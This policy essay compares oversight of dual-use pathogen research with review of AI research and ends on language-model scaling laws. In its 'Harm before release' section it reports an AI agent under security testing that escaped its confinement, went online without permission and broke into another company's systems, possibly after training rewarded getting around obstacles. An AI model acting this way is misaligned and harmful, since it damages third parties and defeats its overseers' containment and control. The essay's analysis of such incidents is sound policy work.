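The suspensions of the antibody projects are harder to explain. Without seeing the individual decisions, we cannot rule out that some projects included an experiment worth stopping, such as a search for viral mutations that escape an antibody. If none did, the suspensions did not improve safety, and they delayed research that could lead fairly directly to treatments.

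The 2014 pause covered fewer projects than the 2025 pause, and NIH began making exceptions within about two months. In 2025, even a project that NIH had flagged by mistake had to wait for the new policy and its review process, so the length of the delay had little to do with the project's danger.

### Reactions to the 2026 policy

The policy that was supposed to resolve this drew criticism from people who disagree about how much oversight pathogen research needs. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist now at Stanford, has argued for years that the government controls risky experiments too loosely. In Reardon (2026), *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he says the ways officials might carry out the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the government intended to discourage anything to do with infectious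 diseases. In the version of the article published by Huxiu, she points out that researchers often cannot predict the result of an experiment, which is why they do it.

Neither Lipsitch nor Gronvall objects to stricter rules as such. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that Lipsitch gave the government's 2024 two-category policy an A minus and found it much clearer than the old guidance. Gronvall was also broadly positive, though she thought the policy's success would depend on how officials interpreted it. Lipsitch gave cautious support to the 2025 order too. According to Harvard Chan School's *Stricter rules on risky research welcomed—with caution*, he said he would have been 95% supportive if the Bush or Biden administration had written it. He worried about how an administration that was cutting science budgets and health agencies would apply it.

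The policy's main terms, such as "substantial risk", are so vague that it can be too lax and too strict at once. An official who thinks the term means a bad outcome is more likely than not would allow most of the experiments that worry Lipsitch, while one who thinks it means a few percent chance of a bad outcome could ban routine work that adapts viruses to mice.

Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should improve safety by investing in facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat illness. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infection-prevention consultant Brenna Doran asked which gap in existing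 safeguards another oversight board would fill.

The government has an answer to Doran. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be able to assess their own work. Since NIH had referred only four projects under the 2017 framework, an independent panel with its own power to audit is a reasonable response.

The rest of the government's case is about who bears the risk. HHS, the health department, quotes its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., as saying that the government has a duty to protect Americans and should not fund research that could endanger them. Bhattacharya argues that the overwhelming majority of biomedical research is beneficial and that the policy reserves the most scrutiny for work with extraordinary risks. According to the policy, the benefits clearly do not outweigh the risks in some cases, and nobody should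 do that research anywhere. Few of the critics quoted here would deny that such cases exist. The critics doubt that the definitions cover only those cases, and the tuberculosis suspensions give them some reason to.

The chilling effect is still a prediction. Researchers could test it by repeating the Dias study with a better control. They would count new grant applications on tuberculosis and influenza before and after July 2026, and compare the change with that for organisms that raise no such concerns. A large relative fall in tuberculosis and influenza applications would show that the policy had changed what people study, but not how much of the lost work was dangerous.

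### How much was lost?

A defender of these restrictions can reply that society loses little by stopping gain-of-function research if the research produces little. GAO looked for evidence of its results in publications from 2019 to 2024 and a few government reports. It found general agreement that the work had taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread, but no broad agreement that it had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

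GAO also interviewed eight experts. Seven said the research had advanced knowledge, although one of them considered the advances only incremental. The experts split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments for specific viruses. One who thought it had helped said scientists used it to generate the COVID-19 virus quickly in cell culture so they could test whether a vaccine worked. One who disagreed said that developers respond to threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a mutation discovered in a laboratory will ever appear outside it.

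Supporters reply that the research helps health officials prepare. If scientists know which mutations help bird flu spread among mammals, officials can watch for them in wild viruses and decide which vaccines to stockpile. The Congressional Research Service cites researchers who make this case, and others who think that computer modeling or work on universal vaccines could achieve as much with less danger. The supporters' argument is plausible, but it would be more convincing with an example of a stockpiling decision that officials would have got wrong without the ferret experiments.

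GAO's finding supports the restrictions less than it first appears to. Only 11 of its sources came from the scientific literature, and seven of those were commentaries. A direct link to a product is also hard to show for any basic research, since a vaccine usually draws on decades of work by many groups. The same review found no illness or outbreak that had definitively resulted from this research, though one of the eight experts believed beyond a reasonable doubt that the research had caused COVID-19. Anyone who dismisses the benefits because nobody has traced them to a product would have to treat the harms the same way.

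Losing the benefits of this research would probably mean understanding a virus somewhat more slowly or less completely, but an accident with a transmissible and lethal strain could kill millions of people. For the few experiments that aim to make such a strain, even a small chance of disaster can outweigh a modest and uncertain benefit, so it is hard to argue that governments restricted this work too much.

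That defense does not apply to the other restricted work. The dispute over benefits mostly concerns influenza viruses and coronaviruses that scientists have altered. It has little bearing on the harm done by restricting access to ordinary anthrax bacteria or suspending an antibody study. The MERS projects were meant to provide a way to test treatments, and NIH decided that they were too useful to stop.

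## What did review miss, and why?

Reviewers have also let through research that many experts think someone should have examined first. A miss need not lead to harm. Six cases follow, though people still argue about whether some of them were misses. We know about all six because somebody published a paper, talked to a journalist or came under investigation. Work that a company or government kept secret would not be among them, so the six probably reflect the weaknesses of academic oversight better than those of oversight in general.

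### A result nobody was looking for

The Australian researchers who made the deadly mousepox strain had hoped to control plagues of mice with an altered virus that would make the animals infertile. Anyone reading their plan would have seen a pest-control project that used a virus harmless to people. *Dual-use decision making* dates policymakers' awareness of the dual-use problem to this study, published in 2001.

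Once the virus existed, the main decision left was whether to publish. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* reports that the Australian government concluded publishing was safer, largely because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without considering what could happen. The argument against publishing was the worry about smallpox. Both arguments are reasonable, and a reviewer at the proposal stage would have had no reason to consider either.

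Later in 2001 two immunologists in Canberra, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued in the *Journal of Virology* that researchers could have predicted the result from earlier work. Such predictions are much easier to make in hindsight. But if they were right, the failure was partly in not asking the right person, because another immunologist reading the plan might have raised the question in time.

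When a result really is a surprise, the most a rule can do is make researchers stop and report it. The 2024 policy partly did this. According to Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight*, the policy covered research that "does result" in a worrying outcome as well as research expected to, but only if the work used a listed agent. The 2026 policy's duty to halt and report applies to any biological agent. That duty would not have prevented the mousepox result, but it would have brought in other people while only one group knew about it.

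### Private money and a horse virus

In January 2018 a group led by David Evans at the University of Alberta reported that it had recreated horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century and now officially exists in only two laboratories. Critics feared that the paper would help someone make smallpox without access to either laboratory's stocks.

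Koblentz (2018) reports in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* that the work was funded by Tonix, an American company that wanted to develop a smallpox vaccine. He found the scientific case for the vaccine weak and the business case weaker. The American funding rules did not apply because the work was privately funded and done in Canada.

That explains only part of the miss, because Canadian institutions had their own obligations. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* reports that, as of 2021, they had to assess dual-use risks regardless of who funded the research. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) write that they obtained every institutional approval they needed and a legal review, and that four federal agencies evaluated the paper at their request.

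Inglesby (2018) argues in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that these approvals did not address the main risk. Biosafety officers ask whether a virus could infect laboratory staff or escape into the neighborhood, and horsepox posed little danger of that kind. The danger came from the information, which could spread anywhere. Evans himself thought that the authorities might not have fully appreciated the significance of the work. The reviewers may therefore have assessed the risks of a horse virus when they needed to consider those of smallpox.

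The two sides also differ over what WHO knew. Inglesby writes that WHO's smallpox research committee, of which Evans was a member, heard about the project only after it was finished. Noyce and Evans say they had told WHO about their research interests. These accounts could both be true, since Noyce and Evans may have described their interests without submitting the project for approval.

An earlier conversation might have changed the outcome. CDC later said it would have shared its own horsepox strain, and Inglesby argues that this would have made synthesis unnecessary. But the researchers also had a commercial reason to synthesize the virus, because a synthetic version left them free to develop a product. A reviewer would have had to ask whether that freedom justified publishing a way to make a relative of smallpox. As far as the public record shows, nobody asked the researchers this before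 they began.

It is less clear how much the paper would help an attacker. Noyce and Evans say that skilled scientists could already find the necessary knowledge in published work, and that the task still takes advanced training and facilities few people have. Inglesby quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on the WHO committee, as saying the paper contained things he would not have known how to do. Other virologists saw no major technical advance. Several people wrote to the publisher to object, but its internal committee allowed publication.

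Nobody knows how much research on enhanced pandemic pathogens is privately funded. White House officials could not tell GAO the amount, and the health department may not know that a private laboratory exists unless the laboratory holds a listed agent. In 2009, GAO recommended that the government put one body in charge of evaluating high-containment laboratories nationwide. The White House disagreed, and as of December 2025 GAO still listed the recommendation as not implemented.

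### The Wuhan grant

In 2014 NIH began funding EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study whether bat coronaviruses could spread to people. Part of the money went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH never referred the project to the health department's panel under the 2017 framework.

NIH officials gave GAO two reasons. The bat viruses had not been shown to infect people, so they did not meet the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen. NIH also did not expect the planned experiments to make the viruses more virulent or transmissible in humans.

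The first reason follows from the framework's wording, but it is a poor guide to danger. The grant's purpose was to find out which bat viruses might threaten people, yet the definition excluded untested viruses along with those that tests had shown to be harmless. Researchers could therefore work on the least understood viruses with less scrutiny than they would have faced for a familiar one.

NIH staff did notice a risk, and they added a condition to the next award after EcoHealth reported in the second year that it had made hybrid coronaviruses. If a hybrid grew more than a set amount faster than the original virus, the researchers had to stop that work. Officials said they had too little data on virulence or transmissibility, so they chose growth as a sign that the project needed another look. This was a sensible way to handle an uncertain forecast, because it relied on something the laboratory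 could measure instead of an argument about what might happen.

The condition failed because NIH did not learn in time that growth had passed the limit. It found out from a progress report that arrived nearly two years late, and it had not followed up when the report was due. EcoHealth disputed this account, saying it had tried to file on time but NIH's online system had locked it out. The health department's inspector general concluded in January 2023 that NIH had given EcoHealth only limited guidance on how to comply, that EcoHealth had not monitored its partners properly, and that NIH had missed opportunities to oversee the research more effectively.

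GAO gives a similar account and adds that NIH refers its grantees to biosafety standards but does not monitor whether they comply. NIH ended the Wuhan part of the award, and the health department later barred the Wuhan institute and EcoHealth from federal funding.

NIH saw the risk in this project and set a limit, but it kept the decision to itself and then failed to check whether the limit was followed. An outside panel might have demanded stricter reporting, but it would have had the same difficulty getting records out of a laboratory in another country.

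### When people disagree about whether the rule applies

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a paper on a virus that combined parts of the original COVID-19 virus and the Omicron variant. The combined virus killed 80% of the laboratory mice they infected, while Omicron killed none and the original virus killed all of them. Newspapers reported that scientists had made a more lethal virus, which was true relative to Omicron, while the university said they had made a less lethal one, which was true relative to the original virus.

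The dispute shows that any rule about "enhancing" a pathogen leaves someone to choose the baseline. The U.S. government's 2026 policy also leaves this open, because it refers to enhancing the harmful consequences of "the biological agent" without explaining which parent is the baseline when the agent is a hybrid.

The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work. NIAID, the NIH institute that funded the laboratory, said it had not known about the experiments beforehand. The university replied that it had no duty to tell NIAID about them, because it had paid for the experiments itself and the NIH grants had supported only tools the laboratory used.

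The Federal Select Agent Program did not cover the Boston study, although it covered very similar hybrid viruses. In April 2021 an official at one institution voluntarily told CDC about planned research that could enhance the COVID-19 virus. CDC responded that November by regulating hybrids of that virus and the 2003 SARS virus. GAO explains that the rule did not cover the Boston hybrid because both its parents were strains of the COVID-19 virus.

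CDC drew the line so narrowly because listing the COVID-19 virus itself would have required laboratories to report every patient sample that contained it, and only registered laboratories could have worked on treatments. The law lets CDC exempt people from such requirements in an emergency for at most 60 days. CDC therefore accepted a possible miss to avoid a very large number of false alarms during a pandemic, which was probably the right choice under that law.

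The mpox case took place inside NIH. Mpox has two main types. The deadlier type kills about 10% of the people it infects and is a select agent. The milder type, which caused the 2022 outbreak, is rarely fatal and is not a select agent. In September 2022 Bernard Moss, a virologist at NIAID, told *Science* that his group planned to give the milder type genes from the deadlier one to learn why their severity differs. Some biosecurity experts objected that this could produce a virus that was dangerous and spread easily.

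After an investigation, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's majority staff reported in June 2024 that NIH had approved the experiment in 2015. They accused the health department and NIH of misleading the committee about the approval for more than a year. The department said that nobody had carried out the experiment, but the committee complained that it had not received documents to prove this. If the department is right, the failure was in the approval and the answers to Congress, and no dangerous virus resulted.

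GAO found a related weakness in NIH's internal policy, which did not require NIH's own review committee to check in-house proposals for enhanced pandemic pathogens until September 2022. The 2017 framework had covered such proposals for almost five years by then.

In both cases, people at the institution that wanted to do the work decided that it needed no further review. They may have been right, but when a definition can reasonably be read two ways, an institution has an interest in choosing the reading that lets it proceed.

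### A model that proposed poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, looked for new medicines with a machine-learning model that proposed molecules and avoided those it predicted would be toxic. In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak at a conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons. To prepare, the company's scientists tried making the model favor toxic molecules instead. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that within hours the model had proposed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including both known agents and new ones.

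Fabio Urbina and colleagues described this in a 2022 article, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. They wrote that they had not thought about misuse before the invitation, even though they had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins. They made none of the molecules, and anyone who wanted to turn a prediction of toxicity into a weapon would still have to find a way to make the substance, obtain the ingredients and survive handling it. Still, they specialized in predicting toxicity and did not see that their predictions could help someone who wanted poison until outsiders raised the question.

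No rule on biological research would have alerted the company to the danger sooner. The American policies cover work with pathogens or biological toxins, and most of the molecules in question were synthetic chemicals. All the work was also done on a computer, and those policies have never required review of computational work. A lack of federal funding doesn't explain the gap, since the company had received NIH grants for its software.

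Even a rule that covered chemicals and computing might have missed the model, because reviewers applying these rules assess what a project is likely to produce, and this one was likely to produce safer drugs. The hazard depended on a later change of purpose that took less than a day, and a committee would have had no dangerous experiment to refuse. To catch the hazard, a reviewer would have had to ask what else the finished tool could do and who could use it.

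The 2026 policy still does not require this, even though the administration's AI plan warned a year earlier that AI could give malicious actors new ways to make harmful pathogens and other biological molecules, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

### Would the rules have caught these cases?

The table shows how four American rules would probably have treated each case if they had been in force at the time. It assumes that the mousepox and horsepox studies took place at an American university that receives federal life-sciences money, and that the mousepox study was federally funded and the horsepox study privately funded. "Before" means before the result existed.

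| Case | Why review missed it | 2012 policy | 2017 framework | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox | Surprise | No; agent not listed | No; not a human pathogen | No; agent not covered | Probably, but after the result unless someone predicted it |
| Horsepox | Outside the funding rules; reviewers looked at the wrong risk | No; agent not listed | No; private money | No; private money and agent not covered | University must assess it before; no outside review |
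| Wuhan coronaviruses | Not referred; poor monitoring | No; agent not listed | No, as NIH read it | Possibly, before | Funding barred before, if China is on the list of countries of concern |
| Boston University hybrid | Disputed scope | No; agent not listed | Disputed | Probably, before, if it counted as federally funded | University must assess it before; outside review depends on funding and on the baseline |
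| Mpox proposal | Disputed scope | No; agent not listed | Disputed | Yes, before | Yes, before; probably prohibited |
| Drug-discovery model | Wrong object | No | No | No; voluntary guidance at most | No |

Several of these entries are judgments. Inglesby thought it unclear whether the 2017 framework would have slowed or stopped the horsepox work, apparently even if it had applied. The horsepox row also shows that the source of funding was not the only gap. The older dual-use policies did not cover the work because horsepox was not one of their 15 listed agents. GAO notes that these policies applied to any work with those agents at an institution with federal life-sciences funding, whoever paid for the project.

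The 2012 policy would not have required review of any of the six cases, although it covered the H5N1 studies that officials were arguing about when they issued it. The 2026 policy would have required an assessment, a report or a refusal for each of the five biological cases, but only the mousepox work would probably have had to wait for the result.

That comparison favors the later rules, because their drafters knew about the earlier misses and could easily write rules to cover them. The 2024 policy, for example, listed the milder type of mpox only if it carried the deadlier type's virulence genes, which is almost a description of the disputed proposal. The fair test is whether a rule catches the next dangerous case, and nobody has any results from the 2026 policy yet.

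The broader rule also causes false alarms, like NIH's suspension of tuberculosis and antibody projects under the order that led to the rule. Barring all federally funded research in a country of concern avoids the need to forecast what a bat virus might do, but it also stops harmless studies there.

Better drafting can fix some of these misses more easily than others. Officials can add an agent to a list or, if Congress agrees, extend a rule to privately funded research. Someone outside the institution has to settle a dispute over scope. The 2026 policy's panel could do that, but normally only for projects that somebody has already flagged. No wording would have let reviewers reliably catch the mousepox result in advance.

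### Did the misses matter?

The mousepox, horsepox and Boston University studies and the drug-discovery model are not known to have harmed anyone, and the mpox experiment may never have happened. GAO's 2026 review found no outbreak that had definitively resulted from gain-of-function research of concern. One of its sources, an American Society for Microbiology report, found no known case of a laboratory worker catching an infection from such research.

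The Wuhan grant is different because the origin of COVID-19 remains disputed. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. That June, a WHO advisory group wrote that most of the available evidence pointed to spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident without information China had not provided. GAO's sources were also divided, and GAO has previously reported that finding the origin of a pandemic is difficult.

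Even if a laboratory accident in Wuhan started the pandemic, that would not show that this grant caused it. NIH has said that the viruses studied under the grant were genetically too different from the COVID-19 virus to have been its source. But NIH could assess only the viruses it knew about, and EcoHealth could not obtain the Wuhan laboratory records that NIH requested. A link to this grant therefore looks unlikely but has not been ruled out.

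These cases are therefore not evidence that missed research has killed people. They are better evidence that the misses exposed people to a risk they had not agreed to, though the strength of that evidence varies. It is strongest for horsepox, because the paper will remain available however cheap and easy DNA synthesis becomes, so a risk that was small in 2018 could grow. It is weakest for the mpox proposal if nobody carried it out.

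The failures of oversight do not depend on where COVID-19 came from. The inspector general's findings about late reports would stand even if the pandemic began in a market, and GAO's findings about private laboratories would stand even if none of those laboratories had ever done anything dangerous. The origin of COVID-19 would change the estimate of how much harm such failures can do. If an accident in this kind of research started the pandemic, it led to millions of deaths. If not, the known death toll from gain-of-function research of concern is zero, and the case for stricter review rests on the harm such research could do.

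## How does AI research differ from pathogen research?

Biological reviewers did best when they could see the hazard in a plan and could make researchers change the plan. Both are harder in AI research, although AI reviewers would have some advantages that biological reviewers lacked. The table compares the two fields on the features that mattered most in the biological cases.

| Feature | Pathogen research | AI research | Reviewing AI is |
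|---|---|---|---|
| Known dangerous materials | Lists let most researchers see that they are outside the rules | No equivalent list | Harder |
| Separate uses | Reviewers can often single out one experiment | The same training improves useful and dangerous abilities | Harder |
| Source of money | Mostly public in the cases that rules covered | Mostly private | Harder, if the rules depend on grants |
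| Copying | A reader of a paper still needs skill and a laboratory | A copied model works as well as the original | Harder |
| Visibility | Officials may not know that a private laboratory exists | The largest training runs need huge data centers | Easier |
| Testing | The most direct test may be unethical | Developers can test a model many times | Easier |
| Withholding | No system existed for sharing the H5N1 details selectively | A company can let chosen partners use a model without giving them a copy | Easier, until release |
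| Accidents during research | Pathogens can infect staff or escape | AI agents have broken out of tests | Similar |

### No list, and one method for every use

A virologist can look up whether an organism is a select agent, but an AI researcher has no similar list to check, because dangerous and harmless models are made from mostly the same ingredients. Developers do list abilities that worry them, but those lists describe finished models, not research projects.

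In 2010 a National Research Council committee considered whether officials could regulate organisms by predicting from their genes how dangerous they would be, instead of relying on a list. According to *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the committee thought such predictions would take decades or longer to become certain enough for regulation. American officials could keep using the list they already had, but AI reviewers would not have one.

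The civilian and military uses of AI are also harder to separate. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with weapons that governments have tried to control by treaty. It rates the civilian and military uses of chemical and biological technology as partly separable, and those of AI as inseparable. It calls a ban on military AI that permits civilian AI "structurally impossible", because the same technology is used in both settings.

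That claim is too strong as a description of all AI research. A project to train a model on new data about what makes viruses spread has an identifiable hazard, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes oversight of this kind of data when scientists create it. A reviewer could treat such a project much like a biology experiment. But the claim fits general capability research well, since largely the same improvements made Mythos Preview good at both repairing software and attacking it.

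### Who pays

The horsepox work fell outside the American rules because it was privately funded, as AI research normally is. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that DURC oversight relies on conditions attached to public money, and that the main developers of generative AI do not depend on such money.

This difference comes more from the law than from the technology. The select-agent laws apply regardless of who funds the research, and legislators could write an AI law the same way. They would still have to define what the law covers, and the lack of a list would again make that difficult.

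### How fast results spread

Someone who reads the horsepox paper still needs training and a laboratory to make the virus, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights has the finished product and needs only computers to run it, which they can rent. Pathogens copy themselves, but people have to grow them, keep them alive and avoid catching them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also finds no obvious parallel to the release of weights in the spread of nuclear weapons, where knowing a weapon's design has often not been enough to build one.

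Other developers also catch up quickly without copying anyone's weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since the best publicly available closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese open-weight model, and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the leading American one. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of general ability, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

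The lag is longer for cybersecurity, one of the abilities that worries people most. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about the same as closed models had six or seven months earlier.

These figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have had stronger models in private for some time, so the interval between a discovery in one laboratory and its appearance in a free download is probably longer than these figures suggest. It is also unclear how much followers rely on studying the leaders' public models. Withholding a model would slow them down if they rely on this heavily, but would gain a few months at most if they would make the same advances anyway.

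Either way, the timetable is much shorter than in biology. Scientists who worry about mirror life think nobody could build it for at least a decade. The panel in the U.S. government's 2026 policy has 90 days to consider a single proposal, which is almost as long as Kimi's whole lag. A 90-day AI review might still be worth having because it would give software companies time to fix flaws, but it could not keep a capability out of circulation for long.

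### Advantages for AI reviewers

Reviewers would at least know where to look for the largest projects. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, which only a few companies have, and requires big, expensive data centers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares computing power with uranium enrichment, which inspectors monitor because a country's enrichment capacity largely determines how soon it could make a bomb. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so two governments could see most of it.

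Computing power shows that a large project is under way and roughly how large it is. But it is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do, and it would not reveal a new training idea tried by a small team on a few machines. A fixed size threshold would also cover more projects every year, since Bogaart and colleagues report that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months. Still, being able to see large projects is a real improvement over pathogen research, where American officials could not tell GAO how much work on enhanced pathogens was privately funded.

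Once a model exists, developers can settle some arguments about it with the kind of direct test that would have been unethical for H5N1. They can give the model the same dangerous task a thousand times, change the conditions and invite outsiders to repeat the test. Experts who disagree about a model can often agree on an experiment, whereas the reviewers in Greene and colleagues' study had only a written description.

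Tests are also less reliable when a model can distinguish them from real use, or when a company knows the questions and trains its model to pass. Anderson-Samways and Acharya find a parallel in the select-agent program, where surprise inspections turned up more high-risk violations than scheduled inspections did. They recommend keeping tests private and changing them often.

Withholding also works better for AI. Nobody had a way to share the H5N1 details selectively, but a company can keep a model on its own computers and let partners use it there, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The partners could start repairing software without being able to pass the model on. This advantage lasts only while the company keeps the weights secure and nobody else publishes an equally capable model.

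### Harm before release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, could find and exploit security flaws. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, reports that an agent escaped its confinement, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The harm came from the research itself, not from an outsider who stole or misused it.

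*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an internal team had seen agents going online without permission about two months earlier. In late June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI also found that its training may have encouraged the behavior, because models had sometimes earned rewards after getting around obstacles in unintended ways. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also broken into real systems during testing, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI's safeguards.

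Withholding the model from the public did not prevent the incident, because it was mainly caused by a research model that only OpenAI could use. The incident also weakens the argument for relying on tests. To find out whether an agent can break into computers, evaluators have to let it try, and they then depend on the test environment to contain it. Biologists also depend on containment when they study a dangerous virus, but nobody can recall a virus that has spread, whereas OpenAI could shut its agents down.

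A senior official at a high-containment laboratory told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that most regulation deals with finished products, such as cars that might crash, while pathogens are already dangerous in the laboratory. In 2023, Anderson-Samways and Acharya thought theft of a model was the clearer danger during AI research, and that harm from a system misbehaving in training was more speculative. Harm from misbehavior is no longer speculative, at least for agents under test, so some AI work needs the equivalent of biosafety: containment, someone with authority to stop a test, and prompt reporting of near misses.

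### Is the analogy any use?

A comparison between two fields can be useful even where they differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that people can learn from seeing why a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. The same applies to comparisons with pathogen research, so each side of this argument may be right about a different part of review.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis, who propose extending the rules on dual-use research of concern (DURC) to AI, convincingly answer the objection that pathogens occur in nature and AI models do not. The ferret-adapted H5N1 viruses did not occur in nature either, and that did not make them harmless. They also prefer the biological comparison to the nuclear one because a bomb needs scarce materials, whereas they thought even individuals could reproduce a powerful language model. Their main example was Stanford's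 Alpaca, which was cheap because its makers adapted a model that Meta had already trained. Training a leading model from the start is still beyond nearly everyone, as enriching uranium is, but once somebody publishes the weights, the model is easier to spread than either a bomb or a virus.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis also recommend very little early review. They would start by testing models for misuse and unintended harm and publishing the results. Most of their other proposals concern training data, marking machine-written text, and dividing responsibility between developers and users. These may be good ideas, but they don't require the DURC categories. Grinbaum and Adomaitis defend the label partly for its symbolic and political value, which is a weak reason to adopt categories that experienced biologists could not apply consistently.

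**Licensing AI like select agents.** Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest a stronger measure, licensing modeled on the registration that laboratories need to work with select agents. The government suspended or revoked 10 registrations between 2003 and 2016, when about 300 institutions were registered. The program also requires permission for a few narrowly defined experiments. From 2014 to 2021, it received 113 requests, found that 20 met the definition of a restricted experiment, and refused 8 of those.

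Eight refusals out of 20 is a far higher rate than any in the records of funders and journals. Reviewers were evidently willing to refuse when the law named both the organisms and the kind of experiment. But AI lacks the features this success depended on. Anderson-Samways and Acharya recognize this, and recommend combining fixed checklists with case-by-case judgment of risk, as Canada does for pathogens. They would require licenses only for the highest-risk models, and would consider pausing development where nobody can assess the risk.

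Canada is a less encouraging model than they suggest, because the horsepox researchers worked there and obtained all the institutional approvals they needed. A broad rule does not help much if reviewers consider the wrong danger. The select-agent program's legal force carries over best. The program binds everyone doing certain work, requires inspections, and lets officials withdraw a license. Similar rules would work well for securing large models and containing AI agents during testing, but they would not help officials identify which research ideas to worry about.

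**AI as a general-purpose tool.** Other critics reject the comparison with pathogens altogether. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that a model is a general-purpose computing device, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. He compares models to web browsers and calculators and says governments should regulate risky applications, in areas such as health care and criminal justice, instead of the development of models (quoted in Willison, 2024). *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) had already likened AI to cryptography because both consist of algorithms, run on ordinary hardware and have many legitimate uses.

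Howard is right about the harm a broad trigger would do. Stopping one flu experiment affects a few laboratories, while stopping a better training method would affect everyone who might have used the result, from doctors to programmers. He also warns that strict rules would leave the full models in the hands of a few large companies, which would then know more than the governments supposed to regulate them. The concentration that makes AI easier to review is therefore partly a danger.

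But biological review never required a guarantee against misuse. DURC covers only direct misuse that a competent person could anticipate. The July incident is also hard to fit into Howard's scheme, because there was no application to regulate. Unlike a calculator, the model broke into another company's computers while OpenAI was testing it.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a project with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan likens AI to electricity or the internet and expects its transformative effects to take decades. He concludes that governments should make society more resilient and help the technology spread. The history of electricity supports this timeline for the economy, since factories and offices take a long time to reorganize, but attackers have much less to reorganize. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used repairs that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions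 of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a rush of serious software flaws in October 2026 as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialize.

Lambert also sees the strain on the people repairing those flaws as a sign that the system is working, which supports Narayanan's emphasis on resilience. In the Firefox test, the obvious defense would be to get repairs to users faster, which would help whether or not anyone had reviewed the research behind the model.

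## Can dangerous capability be foreseen from AI research?

Reviewing AI research before a dangerous capability appears depends on forecasting that capability. The biologists who warned about mirror life could base their forecast on an ordinary bacterium, but AI researchers have no comparable starting point for a model that does not exist yet. They can predict quite accurately how much better a planned model will be at predicting text, but much less accurately which tasks it will be able to do.

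### Scaling laws

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. They measure its error as loss. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −log *p*, and the model's overall loss is the average over many tokens.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), training text and computing power. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to more than 400 models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

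*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. They estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, though later refits changed these constants somewhat. Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, which links the formula to computing power.

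DeepMind's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Ten times the parameters and ten times the text would take a hundred times the computing power and lower the predicted loss to about 1.81, halving the avoidable part of the error. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

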